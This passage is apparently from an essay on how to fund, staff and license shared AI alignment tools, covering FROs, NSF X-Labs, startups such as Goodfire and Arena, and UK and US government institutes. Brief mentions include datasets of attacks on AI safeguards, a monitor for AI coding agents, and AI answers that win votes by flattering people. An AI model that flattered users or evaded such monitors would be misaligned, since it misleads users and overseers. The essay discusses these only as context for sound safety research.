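ARIA also planned to fund something like an FRO, although it didn't use the name. It intended to give £18 million to a nonprofit that would develop machine learning for AI systems with verifiable safety guarantees. In the first phase, it offered to fund up to five teams for three and a half months while they wrote full proposals. ARIA has since cancelled this part of the program in what its *Safeguarded AI* calls a "strategic pivot". Founders who depend on a single public agency can evidently lose their funding before their organization is set up.

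### The US program

In December 2025 NSF announced Tech Labs, a program of up to $1 billion for independent research organizations, and in May 2026 it relaunched the program as X-Labs, with $1.5 billion over ten years. The program begins with a nine-month planning stage, according to R&D World's *NSF's $1.5 billion X-Labs initiative promises flexibility but leaves key questions unanswered*. NSF's rules allow each team up to $1.5 million for that stage and, if it advances, up to $50 million a year. The planning money is close to what Convergent wanted, a small initial grant to find out whether a larger project makes sense.

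Spread evenly over ten years, $1.5 billion provides $150 million a year. That would support only three teams at the maximum rate, or 21 at $7 million a year, which is typical for an FRO.

In December 2026 NSF named the first seven teams it intends to fund, all developing scientific instruments. One is Theia Labs, a Convergent project to map proteins and sugars inside tissue. NSF has announced four other topics, including quantum systems and "Super Intelligence for Physical Systems", but none on AI safety. In September it asked the public to suggest more topics, so alignment researchers can still propose one.

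The program's aims may not suit them. NSF wants X-Labs to go beyond publications and datasets and produce commercially viable platforms that are ready for private investors. Rodriques had instead told FAS that federal money for FROs would add most by supporting open-source and other work with no commercial prospects yet. A hosted service with paying corporate customers might qualify for X-Labs, but a free collection of alignment tests would have a hard time qualifying.

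### End dates in a fast-moving field

A fixed end date suits a dataset better than a service. If a dataset team releases its work in the third year of five, it can spend two years correcting errors and then leave behind files that anyone can copy. Before it closes, a team that runs a hosted service has to find someone to pay $1.2 million a year to keep it running, or its users will lose the service. Software falls in between. Old versions of Lean will still run after the FRO ends, but a language that people use every day needs continual repairs.

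Rodriques treats five years as a guideline and thinks three or seven would be fine if the work requires it. This flexibility makes sense for a project that is nearly finished. But if every FRO can extend its term, FROs become ordinary nonprofit institutes with unusually narrow purposes, and their funders lose the option of letting the money run out.

The present pace of AI is a more serious objection. If the length of task that models can complete keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will be about 100,000 times as long in five years. That extrapolation is unreliable, but AI is changing too fast for anyone to write a useful five-year specification for a test suite. An FRO could afford the $24 million set of very long tasks described earlier, but it would spend most of its budget on tests that might stay useful for only a year.

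Even launching an FRO can take too long. Convergent was explaining its UK call to applicants in January 2025, and the two FROs launched in April 2026, more than 14 months later. At the same rate, the length of task that models can complete would have doubled about four times in that period.

Some products lose their value more slowly. The Pythia models stayed useful for years because researchers were not using them to measure the best available AI. A proof checker also remains useful as models improve, since better models produce more proofs to check. For products like these, a five-year term may be reasonable.

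For most other alignment tools, a smaller and shorter FRO seems better. Ten people working for two years would cost $7 million at the midpoint rate, and AI agents could write much of the code that once required a larger team. The first go/no-go test could come after three months. The project's budget and duration would both be below Convergent's usual range. It would also need a funder able to decide in weeks, as Coefficient Giving did with Resolution.

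## Building the product in a startup

Convergent Research looks for projects that would never make an investor any money, but some shared tools earn money, at least indirectly. A startup can build one of those without waiting for a donor or government to fund it, but it will usually give away only the parts that help it sell something else.

### When a company gives a product away

In the earlier example, a lone backer of the $400,000 tool had to capture 40 percent of its value to break even. A startup can break even without charging for the tool if the free release brings in at least $400,000 of profit elsewhere.

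Startups that build shared tools usually publish the core software and charge for running it. If a hosted version earns $4,000 a year in profit per customer, 50 customers bring in $400,000 over two years, enough to pay for the tool. The company wants the free version to be good enough to attract users, but it also has a reason to leave out features that customers will pay for, such as security controls or support for the largest models.

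Free tools also attract staff. Recruiters often charge up to a quarter of a new employee's first-year pay, or about $60,000 for an engineer who earns $250,000. A tool that cost $400,000 to build therefore pays for itself if it attracts seven such engineers whom the company would otherwise have hired through recruiters. But the company gets most of this benefit soon after release, so it has little reason to keep repairing the tool.

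A startup may also sell a client early access to data that it later releases publicly. Suppose an AI developer pays $400,000 for six months of exclusive access to a dataset of 20,000 attacks on AI systems. The developer gets time to repair its safeguards, and then the startup releases the dataset for free. By then the dataset is safer to publish but less useful, because fewer of the attacks still work.

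### What investors rule out

Goodfire is a San Francisco startup that works on interpretability. Its *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* announced a $150 million investment in February 2026, at a valuation of $1.25 billion. For the new investors to triple their money, Goodfire has to become worth $3.75 billion, even if it issues no more shares.

For comparison, Arena, a startup that ranks AI models, was valued at $3.1 billion, about 31 times its annualized revenue of slightly more than $100 million, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). At the same generous multiple, Goodfire would need about $120 million a year. Its research platform, Silico, costs companies $1,000 per user per month, as The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico* reports, so Goodfire would have to sell 10,000 subscriptions, probably many times the number of people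 who do interpretability research for safety.

A company in this position has to find most of its customers outside alignment research. Goodfire could not justify its valuation with a product that only grant-funded academics wanted. It also sells research projects that can cost more than $1 million each, and its partners include Microsoft and the Mayo Clinic.

### What a public benefit corporation's charter binds

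Many AI safety startups are public benefit corporations (PBCs). When it incorporates, a PBC must define the social good it will pursue (Fortune, 2025). Delaware, where many American startups register, requires a PBC's directors to balance that public benefit against the financial interests of shareholders and the interests of others affected by the company's conduct. If the directors reject a high offer for the company so that a tool stays free, they can cite the charter to defend their decision.

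The charter gives the directors more freedom than obligation to pursue the public benefit. Only shareholders can sue them for failing to balance that benefit against profit, so a researcher who loses access to a tool has no claim. In a private company, the shareholders who sue must together own at least 2 percent of the shares. The directors must report on the public benefit every two years, but only to shareholders, who can give up PBC status by majority vote.

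The law doesn't require a public benefit corporation (PBC) to publish code, keep a service running or refuse a buyer. Anthropic and OpenAI are both PBCs, and neither publishes the weights of its best models. A donor who wants a startup to release something should therefore put the release, its license and its date in a contract.

Apollo Research, the group that moved its tests to Inspect, became a PBC in 2026. It had operated under a fiscal sponsor, a charity that receives donations for a project and takes legal responsibility for it. Apollo Research (2026) explained that demand for its tests and research was growing quickly and would be hard to meet as a nonprofit. It also expects AI safety to become a large market. Investors led by the firm 50Y are paying for a separate product team, whose first product will monitor AI coding agents. Donors will still support Apollo's governance work and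 some of its research.

The new company bought the intellectual property it wanted from the nonprofit, at a price set by an outside valuer. The sale was fair to the donors who had funded the original work, since the nonprofit intends to spend its remaining money on the same mission. Apollo also reserved one of its three board seats for a "mission director", who is independent of the company and its funders and is allowed to put the mission first. When the board grows to six, it will have a second mission director. The other directors could still outvote them, by two to one now or four to two later.

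Luthien, another safety group that is becoming a PBC, relies more on its founders. Their shares carry seven times the usual votes. If they own a fraction *f* of all shares, they have a majority as long as

*7f > 1 − f*,

which means *f* must be more than one eighth. Luthien's charter also lets an outside guardian of the mission elect a director, but the company has postponed the appointment and set no deadline. The founders can therefore resist investors for a long time, but nobody can yet resist the founders if they change their minds.

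### Goodfire

Goodfire's early products used sparse autoencoders, which turn a model's internal numbers into a form that people can interpret more easily. Let *x* be the list of numbers at one point in the model. The autoencoder computes a much longer list, *h*, and then tries to rebuild the original from it:

*h = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)*

*x̂ = W₂h + b₂*

Here *x̂* is the rebuilt list, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The autoencoder learns the values of *W* and *b* by minimizing

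*‖x − x̂‖² + β‖h‖₁*.

The first term penalizes errors in rebuilding *x*. The second penalizes the total size of the entries in *h*, so most of them end up at zero. A larger β makes more of them zero. The remaining entries, called features, often correspond to something recognizable, such as conciseness. A researcher can increase the conciseness feature, put the altered numbers back into the model and see whether its answers get shorter.

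Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* introduced a public demonstration in September 2024. That December, Goodfire launched Ember, a hosted service that let other people's programs use sparse autoencoder features, and promised to release the underlying autoencoders within weeks. It released them in January 2025 for two of Meta's open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B.

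Goodfire removed about 30 percent of the features from the smaller released version and 3.5 percent from the larger. Some were dead features, which never became active, but others concerned harmful content such as graphic descriptions of crimes. Goodfire had reason to be careful, but alignment researchers who study harmful behavior may need those features most.

By February 2026 Goodfire had stopped supporting the original demonstration and its programming interface. Goodfire still lists six models on the sharing platform Hugging Face, including both Llama autoencoders, but has not updated any of them since August 2025. Neuronpedia, a separate interpretability website, added the larger Llama autoencoder by popular demand, and visitors could still browse its features there in July 2026.

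The Hugging Face page showed 64 recent downloads for the smaller Llama autoencoder and 55 for the larger. These counts understate their use, since people can study the autoencoders on Neuronpedia without downloading them, but the audience for these particular models still seems small.

Goodfire's main product is now Silico, which helps researchers inspect and change models. Verdantix, a research firm, lists a version that individual researchers can download for Macs and another that companies can run on their own systems. Goodfire has promised discounts and grants for safety researchers. These would help them, but Goodfire could withdraw a discount more easily than an open license.

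Goodfire also benefits from other groups' open releases. It trained its first autoencoder on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a million conversations collected by the academic group behind Arena. In 2026 it used open training data and software from Ai2 to trace a model's unwanted behavior to individual training examples. Ai2, a nonprofit, had paid for this material, and Goodfire, a company worth more than $1 billion, used it for free. Public goods should work this way, but a donor may reasonably ask such a company to publish its results in return.

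Goodfire's independence is less certain than its funding. Anthropic was among the investors in its $50 million round in 2025, according to Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*. In November 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported that OpenAI had considered buying the company. OpenAI's leaders had talked to Goodfire while OpenAI's staff were trying to understand how their own company's AI had caused security breaches. At $5 billion, the investors from February would have quadrupled their money in less than a year. A buyer could keep Silico for itself, though a sale would not affect the files researchers already have.

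### LMArena

Arena, known until 2026 as LMArena, began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. Visitors to its website enter a request, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Arena's *FAQ* explains that it ranks the models with the Bradley-Terry method, which gives each model a strength. If two models have strengths *a* and *b*, the first wins with probability

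*eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)*.

A model that wins three quarters of its contests against another is stronger by ln 3, or about 1.1. The method can rank two models without comparing them directly, as long as comparisons with other models link them.

The founders of LMArena, later called Arena, set up a company in April 2025, according to Contrary Research. It raised $100 million that May, $150 million in January 2026 and $200 million in October, for a total of $450 million. The company started selling evaluations to AI developers and other companies in September 2025. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reported that annualized revenue had reached $100 million by June. Customers pay according to use, so this revenue could fall quickly if they tested fewer models.

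Arena still publishes a good deal, including its ranking code and the full history of its leaderboards, which cover hundreds of models. In July 2025, LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* released 140,000 conversations. But Arena now shares only a very small part of the data it collects. In January, the company reported 50 million votes since its first investment and 145,000 openly released contests, a number equal to about 0.3 percent of the votes.

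The university project's written rules were less restrictive. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* from that period said that the project released data from the platform, without specifying how much. By April 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* offered only "a fraction" of it. The policy says that anyone can still audit the leaderboard with the public data, but such an audit would be imprecise. If 145,000 contests were spread evenly over 400 models, each model would appear in 725, and its estimated win rate would have a margin of error of about 3.6 percentage points either way. That is too wide to separate models that win 51 and 53 percent of the time.

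AI developers get more, since they can test several unreleased versions of a model on the site and Arena gives them conversation data to help improve it. *How to Fix the Chatbot Arena?* argues that Arena should release all its data, so that a developer with many models on the site has no advantage over one with few. Outside researchers would also gain a rare record of what people ask AI systems and which answers they prefer.

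Privacy is one reason for Arena not to publish its full voting record, although it already removes personal information from the data it shares. Arena also has a commercial reason. When LMArena announced its first investment, Bucky Moore of the investment firm Lightspeed called the voting record "one of the most valuable data assets in AI". Publishing all of it would let competitors and customers have much of what those investors had paid for, for free.

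Arena's rankings have never mainly measured alignment. People may vote for an answer because it flatters them, so a high rank can even be a sign of poor alignment. In October 2026 the company released an Alignment Index, meant to measure how AI departs from human values in real use. Alignment researchers will find it much more useful if they can examine the conversations behind the scores.

### Elicit and Conjecture

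Elicit is an AI assistant that finds research papers and extracts information from them. It began inside Ought, a nonprofit that studied how AI could help people reason in steps they could check. In September 2023 Elicit became an independent public benefit corporation with $9 million from investors. Ought believed this would let Elicit raise money and grow. Data Phoenix reports that the nonprofit kept a stake in the company. If Elicit becomes valuable, Ought will have more to spend on its mission, which is an advantage over giving the product away.

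The company has since grown to serve more than 2 million researchers and has raised $33 million in total, according to *Elicit*, a company profile from April 2026. Alignment researchers can use Elicit to read papers, but it is a finished service that they can't modify or build on as they can with Inspect or a dataset.

Ought also released open tools, including the Interactive Composition Explorer, which shows how a program splits a question into smaller ones for a language model. These tools were closer to alignment infrastructure than Elicit was, but investors had much less reason to fund them. Ought's team doubted it would have built a product if it had been working on a more theoretical alignment problem, such as getting a model to reveal what it knows.

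Conjecture, a London company that former EleutherAI members helped found in 2022, made its most lasting contribution to shared research with a free report that December. In it, Conjecture researchers led by Lee Sharkey described early experiments using sparse autoencoders to find features in neural networks. Goodfire cites the report first among the work its own autoencoders build on. Sharkey went on to co-found Apollo Research and then joined Goodfire, as Menlo Ventures' *Leading Goodfire’s $50M Series A to Interpret How AI Models Think* mentions.

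Conjecture's investors funded an idea that helped other companies at least as much as it helped Conjecture. The company had a policy of restricting research that might speed up AI capabilities, and it later concentrated on its own approach to building controllable AI. Both choices were reasonable for a safety company worried about dual use, but they left less for outsiders to build on.

### Gemma Scope

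Goodfire's six models are few compared with Gemma Scope, a collection of more than 400 sparse autoencoders that Google DeepMind released in July 2024 for Gemma 2, Google's family of open models. They covered every layer of the two smaller models and some layers of the largest. Having an autoencoder for every layer lets a researcher trace a feature through the model to see where it came from, whereas an autoencoder for a single layer shows only that the feature is present. *AI labs can boost external safety research*, an early list of what developers had done for outside researchers, included these autoencoders among Google DeepMind's contributions.

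Google DeepMind estimated the computing at roughly a fifth of what OpenAI used to train GPT-3, which would be about 6 × 10²² operations. A processor that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second would need about 44,000 hours, which would cost $88,000 at a rental price of $2 an hour. This estimate excludes failed attempts and salaries, and real training is often less efficient. Storage would have cost an outsider more, because the team saved about 20 petabytes of the models' internal numbers. At an assumed $20 per terabyte per month, storing that much would cost $400,000 a month.

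A well-funded nonprofit such as Ai2 could have afforded the computing, but it would have had much more trouble finding the storage and a team that already knew how to train hundreds of autoencoders. Goodfire was only a few months old, and building a complete set to give away would have used up a large part of its $7 million in seed funding. Academics had released autoencoders for small models such as GPT-2, but a doctoral student gets little credit for training hundreds more.

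Google DeepMind had the researchers, the computers and its own use for the results, much as Anthropic did with Petri, but its advantage didn't last long. Three months later, *Llama Scope* (2024), an academic project, released 256 autoencoders for Llama 3.1 8B. The set was smaller and covered only one model, but it showed that a university group could produce something similar once others had worked out the method.

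What a large developer gives away also depends on its research plans. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Google DeepMind's interpretability team published in December 2025, describes a shift from trying to reverse-engineer whole models to solving more immediate problems. The team still released a second Gemma Scope that month, for the newer Gemma 3 models, but outside users had no say in that decision.

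### Speed, pay and customers

Startups can move fast. By April 2025, less than a year after it was founded, Goodfire had released a demonstration, a hosted service and two sets of open files. The FROs in the British program took longer than that to get from the first call to their launch. Startups can also offer equity, which helps them compete with AI developers for engineers.

Paying customers also quickly show a startup whether its product is useful. A grant-funded team can spend two years on a tool that nobody wants, while a startup that does so usually runs out of money. Apollo's customers may tell it within weeks that its monitor raises too many false alarms, which alignment researchers would want to know too. But customers show only what is useful to them. Goodfire's customers have led it toward medical discoveries and models that make fewer factual errors, and no customer is likely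 to ask for a complete set of autoencoders that its own competitors can also use.

Files released by startups have remained available even when the companies lost interest, because other people could copy and host them. Arena's free website has also survived, and drew 10 million visitors a month by June 2026, according to Sacra. Visitors' votes add to the data that Arena sells, so the company would lose money by closing the site. Goodfire's free demonstration produced nothing comparable to sell. A funder can therefore judge how long a startup's free service is likely to last by asking how much the company earns from its free users.

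Sometimes paying for the service makes more sense. The hosted service in the earlier example costs $1.2 million a year to run. For 40 researchers, Silico subscriptions at the full company price would cost $480,000, and Goodfire would maintain the software. The saving could be much smaller, though, because the researchers might still have to pay for processors, which make up much of the cost of the hosted service. Goodfire could also raise the price, change the product's purpose or be sold.

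## Recruiting and keeping the staff

Startups can pay engineers partly in shares. Government laboratories and nonprofits, including FROs, can offer only salaries and benefits. A funder who compares salaries alone will therefore underestimate how far AI developers can outbid the groups that build shared tools.

### Salaries and shares

UK AISI publishes its pay scale. A June 2026 advertisement, AI Security Institute's *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, offers most successful applicants £85,000 to £95,000 and exceptional ones up to £115,000. The full scale runs from £65,000 to £145,000 and is outside the government's usual pay framework for digital jobs. About half of each salary is a "technical allowance" added to the civil service base. The institute also pays 28.97 percent of the base into a pension, or about £12,800 for an engineer on the expected grade.

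At $1.30 to the pound, £95,000 plus the pension contribution is worth about $140,000 a year, a little over half the $250,000 assumed earlier for an engineer. Even the top of the scale is worth about $215,000 with the pension. But the $250,000 is an American figure, and it overstates what the institute has to match for someone who wants to stay in London.

Some nonprofits pay much more. METR's *Careers* page describes its base salaries, which exclude equity, as competitive with those of top AI developers. METR also matches employees' retirement savings up to 8 percent of salary, or $20,000 for someone earning $250,000. Resolution says it pays well above the norms for nonprofits and universities but won't match the equity that AI developers offer.

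Shares can matter more than salary. Suppose an AI developer offers an engineer $250,000 a year and $1 million in shares that vest over four years, so the engineer receives part of them each year and loses the rest by leaving. This is worth $500,000 a year, or $750,000 if the shares double in value before they vest. A nonprofit that matches only the salary offers between a third and a half of the total. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the largest equity packages can turn early employees into billionaires, and no charity can raise salaries enough to match that.

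A startup's shares are riskier. If an engineer gets 0.5 percent of a company that has a one in ten chance of being worth $1 billion, the shares are worth $500,000 on average, but nine times out of ten they pay nothing. Raising a lot of money also doesn't guarantee that staff will stay. Thinking Machines, a startup that trains general-purpose models, raised about $2 billion in July 2025. Fortune (2026) reported the following January that several staff were leaving, at least one of them for OpenAI.

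FRO founders are more optimistic about hiring. Marblestone and Gamick describe an early worry that scientists wouldn't give up academic freedom, a secure university post or valuable shares to build tools for other people. Their FROs have since hired former heads of university departments and people who helped found large corporate laboratories. They conclude that attracting talent is "not an obstacle", but admit that even with competitive salaries, FROs must work hard to compete with major technology companies for some senior posts.

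Both statements may be true of Convergent's FROs, most of which work in biology, brain technology and ocean science, where AI developers are not the main rival employers. An FRO that built alignment tools would mostly recruit people whom AI developers also want. Its budget would let it match their offers for a few people, most obviously those whose departure would do the most harm to the product, but not for everyone. Raising pay from $250,000 to $500,000 for a team of 20 would add $25 million over five years to a $35 million budget, while doing so for two people would add $2.5 million.

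| Employer | Salary for an engineer | Shares | Main threat to the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit institute | Near AI developers' level at METR; much lower at small groups such as EleutherAI | None | A large grant ends |
| Government laboratory | Usually £85,000 to £95,000 at UK AISI, plus a pension | None | Ministers cut the budget or change the task |
| Focused research organization | Competitive for most posts, by its founders' account | None, unless a company takes over the product | The planned end date |
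| Startup | Depends on how much it has raised | Yes, but often worthless | The money runs out or a buyer drops the product |
| AI developer | The level that METR tries to match | Yes, sometimes worth more than the salary | The company changes its research plans |

A company that takes over an FRO's product could promise shares to the FRO's staff. This would help the FRO recruit, but it would also give the staff a reason to keep the best parts of the product for the company.

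### Reasons to turn down more money

Geoffrey Irving led a research team at Google DeepMind before starting at UK AISI in April 2024. In *Why I joined AISI*, he doesn't mention money among his reasons. He thought safety research was progressing too slowly, and that senior technical people were especially scarce in work connected to policy. He asked many people for advice, and all but one thought the government job was the better choice. He had also felt uneasy at AI developers because safety research can speed up AI progress. He wrote the article to recruit others, so it dwells on the job's attractions. Still, someone who shares his unease may not want a developer's job at any salary.

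Access to models also attracts staff. UK AISI advertises access to several frontier models before their release, and its advertisement mentions reasoning traces (the working a model writes out before answering) from more than one developer. An engineer at Anthropic can't expect to see OpenAI's unreleased models. A small nonprofit or an FRO that works only with open models can't offer this access, so it may have to pay more or choose an unusually interesting product to attract staff.

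Researchers also care about publishing, because papers help them get their next job. UK AISI promises opportunities to publish, and Resolution plans to publish by default. But an employer can withdraw such a promise, as the reported pause at CAISSI showed. Engineers who maintain software need papers less if their code is public, since future employers can read it.

Government jobs are usually considered secure. British civil servants at risk of losing theirs may be offered interviews for other government posts if they meet the minimum requirements. An FRO can't offer anything similar, and hiring gets harder as its end date approaches. Someone who replaces a colleague in the last year of a five-year FRO will need another job within months, so the FRO may have to leave the post empty or pay a contractor.

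Location also affects whom an organization can hire. According to its job advertisement, UK AISI asks staff to work in person three days a week, in London or possibly in one of several other British cities. It may accept applicants of any nationality, but they must pass security checks. Resolution's main office is in Berkeley, California, but it also has remote staff in London and Melbourne. This lets it hire people who don't want to move, though one of its arguments for a large institute is that researchers should be in the same building.

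### What departures do to a product

Shared tools suffer when people leave because documentation never records everything. The person who wrote a scoring program may be the only one who remembers why it ignores certain answers. If a fraction *q* of a team leaves each year, the share of the original members still there after *t* years is

*(1 − q)ᵗ*.

If a founding team of ten loses 20 percent of its remaining members each year, about three people (33 percent) will be left after five years, compared with about six (59 percent) if it loses 10 percent each year.

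Both rates are realistic for AI companies. SignalFire (2025), an investment firm, found that 80 percent of Anthropic's employees were still there at the end of their second year, compared with 78 percent at Google DeepMind, 67 percent at OpenAI and 64 percent at Meta. If people leave at a steady rate, about 11 percent leave Anthropic each year, 12 percent leave Google DeepMind, 18 percent leave OpenAI and 20 percent leave Meta.

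Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) cautions that Anthropic and OpenAI were too small and too young for anyone to judge their retention well. The direction of movement between labs can also change. According to Fortune (2025), SignalFire found that engineers were almost 11 times as likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic as to move the other way, and eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic. By August 2026, another firm's data showed both OpenAI and Anthropic gaining staff and DeepMind losing them.

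SignalFire's retention figures cover large employers whose unvested shares give people a reason to stay. Nonprofits and government institutes don't offer shares, but they may attract people who care less about money, so their retention rates could be higher or lower. A funder can ask an applicant how many of its past hires stayed for two years, though a small group gives only a rough estimate. If eight of ten hires stayed, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44 to 97 percent.

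A team can protect itself against departures by training several people to understand each part of the product. Suppose two people understand the scoring program and 20 percent of staff leave each year. The chance that at least one is still there after five years is 55 percent. Training a third person raises that chance to 70 percent. Keeping two trained people but cutting departures to 10 percent a year raises it to 83 percent.

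These figures hold only if people decide independently whether to leave, and often they don't. The core of the Olmo team left Ai2 within a few months, and several members of UK AISI's alignment team left to start the same nonprofit. When colleagues leave together, having three people who understand a program may protect it little better than having one.

Higher pay can reduce departures, but the savings on replacements alone justify only a modest raise. If a recruiter charges $60,000 and a new engineer earning $250,000 a year needs six months to become fully useful, each departure costs about $185,000. Cutting yearly departures from 20 to 10 percent in a ten-person team saves one replacement a year, or $18,500 per employee, about 7 percent of salary. A larger raise makes sense only if the lost knowledge is worth more than the cost of hiring and training, as it may well be for the main author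 of a widely used tool.

An employer that can't offer shares can instead retain staff with a bonus for staying until an agreed date. This suits an FRO particularly well, because its staff have reason to start looking for their next jobs before the work is finished.

How much retention matters depends on the product. If a two-year dataset project loses 20 percent of its staff each year, 64 percent of the original team remains at the end, and departures after that do little harm if the files and instructions are good. A hosted service needs people who understand it for as long as it runs. Test suites fall in between, since each new version needs new tasks but can reuse much of the old scoring code.

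### Moves from the UK AI Security Institute

Irving, UK AISI's chief scientist, announced in May 2026 that he would leave. In his farewell essay, *Reflections on AISI*, he calls the institute his favorite job so far and gives family reasons for moving back to the San Francisco Bay Area. He planned to stay on as an adviser and encouraged experienced researchers to apply for his job.

Other members of the alignment team joined Irving at Resolution, including Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau. In Resolution's launch announcement, the founders explain why they preferred an independent organization to an AI developer, but not why each of them left government, so their departures shouldn't be taken as a judgment on government work. Irving still advises the institute and so has reason to be polite about it, but his praise is fairly specific. He writes that bureaucratic friction decreased during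 his time there because good results persuaded people to give the institute more freedom.

His views on independent research changed more than his views on government. When he left DeepMind, he believed most of the safety research he wanted to do belonged at an AI developer, which had larger computers and better access to the most capable models. He now calls this "a bad take". Some experiments are still easiest inside a company, such as those that need full-scale training runs or complete access to a frontier model's internals. But he thinks people at AI developers easily come to believe that the research they are best placed to do is also the most important.

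Irving says some of UK AISI's work is valuable because the institute is part of a government. In his first days there, he helped check the technical wording of commitments for an international summit in Seoul. Other work is valuable because the institute is an independent organization with talented staff, and that work could also succeed elsewhere. Founders of shared infrastructure can use this distinction to decide what needs a government employer. A researcher who changes jobs can keep working on an open evaluation framework, but can't easily bring along a state's agreements with several AI developers.

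For example, JJ Allaire, Inspect's lead developer, joined UK AISI in 2024, co-founded Meridian Labs the next year, and has also been a visiting researcher at the US center, according to the biography *Joseph J. Allaire*. Because Inspect was open, he could keep working on it after leaving the government. If it had been secret, the institute would have had to replace him, and he would have had to start again or ask for permission.

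Not everyone who leaves goes on to build tools. Tom Reed worked at UK AISI, mainly on testing models before their release, then moved to the policy research group GovAI. He now hosts a podcast at 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organization. UK AISI no longer has him as a tester, but he brings his knowledge of how such tests work to public interviews.

Some senior people have stayed. Jade Leung was already the institute's chief technology officer in May 2024, when the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* put its technical team at more than 30 researchers. In September 2026 Leung became the institute's vice-chair (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026) and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce. The second post suggests a different risk for a successful government team, since ministers may want its best people for other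 work.

UK AISI has also kept recruiting. In June it advertised a job on a team that studies whether tests remain reliable as models become harder to understand. The institute already employed people who had worked at Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind, so researchers move into government as well as out of it.

### Departures from the US center

Politics has affected staffing much more in the United States. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the center now called CAISI, left in February 2025, when its parent agency, NIST, also had no permanent director. Kelly wrote at the time that no other group in the US government could match the center's technical skill or expertise, according to Fortune (2025). Later that month, Axios reported that NIST was preparing to cut 497 people, including 74 postdoctoral researchers, and described the center as "gutted". The center still continued to test models,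 so it evidently kept or replaced enough people to do so.

A Chinese report by 张, *特朗普新任命的“AI沙皇”辞职，白宫AI战略再生变数*, cites The Washington Post's sources as saying that Collin Burns was removed as director in April 2026 because of past work at Anthropic, with which the administration was in conflict. If this is right, the center has a serious problem. Many of the people best qualified to test frontier models have worked for the companies that make them, and they now have reason to fear that they could lose their jobs if the administration is in a dispute with a former employer.

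Stanciuc (2026), in *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*, reported that the next director, Chris Fall, resigned while the US government was rethinking its policy on frontier models. Neither he nor the government gave a reason at the time.

The center could lose its most experienced managers under the plan to move three senior officials to the White House, although they would still work on AI for the government. They would report to science director Michael Kratsios and national cyber director Sean Cairncross. Six months earlier, according to Reuters, the commerce secretary had invited both men to help manage the center.

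Better pay would probably have prevented few of these changes of director. It might help keep engineers, but those who expect a new director every few months and don't know whether the next test will be published have other reasons to leave. A founder who wants to place a product in a government laboratory should therefore look at how long its directors have stayed as well as what it pays.

### When departures help other groups

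When someone moves from one builder of shared tools to another, the field can benefit even if the first employer suffers. People take their skills with them and often keep working with former colleagues. METR and Apollo Research already used Inspect when Allaire left government, so his work at Meridian could benefit them as much as before. Resolution's founders had worked together while some were at UK AISI and others at Timaeus, and gave that experience as one reason for joining forces.

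But if the first employer fills the vacancy by hiring from a third group, that group then has a vacancy. Suppose Resolution hires a maintainer from EleutherAI, which hires a replacement from a university laboratory. The chain ends only when somebody new enters the field or a group leaves the job unfilled. Resolution doesn't plan to train newcomers, but UK AISI accepts applicants with a range of experience. Irving recommends government to people early in their careers, partly because they can learn from leading researchers there. If some of them later leave for nonprofits, the government will have trained staff for those nonprofits too.

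Moves to AI developers are harder to judge. An engineer may improve the developer's safety tests or may make its models more capable. Either way, outside groups benefit only if the developer publishes the work. The engineer may also no longer have time to answer questions about the old tool.

A funder can pay for a departing maintainer to spend three months working alongside a successor. At a salary of $250,000 a year, the overlap costs an extra $62,500 or so, roughly what a recruiter would charge to find the successor.

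## Deciding who may use the product and on what terms

An open license like Inspect's gives the owner almost no say over who uses the product. Stricter terms give the owner more control over misuse and sometimes bring in income, but they shut out people who would have used the product well or found mistakes in it.

### From open license to full secrecy

| Terms | Reuse | Checking by outsiders | Protection against misuse |
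|---|---|---|---|
| Open license | Anyone can copy, change and build on the product | Complete | None after release |
| Research-only license | Academics can build on it, but companies can't sell the result | Complete | Weak, since the owner has to discover violations |
| Vetted download | Approved users only | By approved users | Fair, until someone leaks a copy |
| Hosted access | Whatever the service supports | Users can repeat experiments but can't inspect everything | Better, since the operator can log use and refuse people |
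| Full secrecy | None | Only through auditors or published procedures | Best, if the owner's security holds |

An owner can set different terms for different parts of a product. In the earlier example, the owner of the attack dataset could release the labeling software under an open license, give only vetted users access to attacks that still work, and keep part of the dataset secret for testing detectors.

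Research-only licenses are hard to enforce. Princeton CITP's *How the National AI Research Resource can steward the datasets it hosts* describes a study of how almost 1,000 papers used datasets. The study found evidence that many companies get around such licenses by downloading a model that researchers trained on the data and using it in a product. Derived datasets cause similar problems. Researchers have made at least 20 new datasets from Labeled Faces in the Wild, a face recognition dataset. One of them adds labels for race and gender, which could help someone build a system for tracking ethnic minorities.

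Princeton CITP recommends that a host review derived datasets and models before release, and maintain a way to contact everyone who has downloaded the original. Some owners have withdrawn prominent datasets without being able to tell the people who already had copies. For alignment tools, a ban on commercial use might exclude the wrong people. Apollo Research, for example, is now a company that sells tests, so it might be unable to use a dataset that any university could use.

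Vetting costs money and takes time. If 500 people apply each year and each application takes two hours to check, that is 1,000 hours, or about half of one person's working year. The delay may matter more, because an applicant who waits six weeks for a test suite that stays useful for seven months loses about a fifth of its useful life.

Biologists are used to access checks. *The challenges faced by living stock collections in the USA* describes collections that send organisms to qualified researchers or let them do particular experiments on site, much as a hosted service lets researchers run experiments on a model. AI has fewer established practices for granting access. RUSI (2026), a British defense and security think tank, sets out the security risks of giving outside evaluators access to frontier models and calls for common access tiers. Google supported RUSI's project.

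Access can also widen in stages. The owner of the attack dataset could give it to AI developers and vetted researchers immediately, then publish it after 90 days so that developers have time to repair their safeguards first. The owner should announce the publication date in advance, because otherwise any developer that is late with its repairs has reason to ask for more time.

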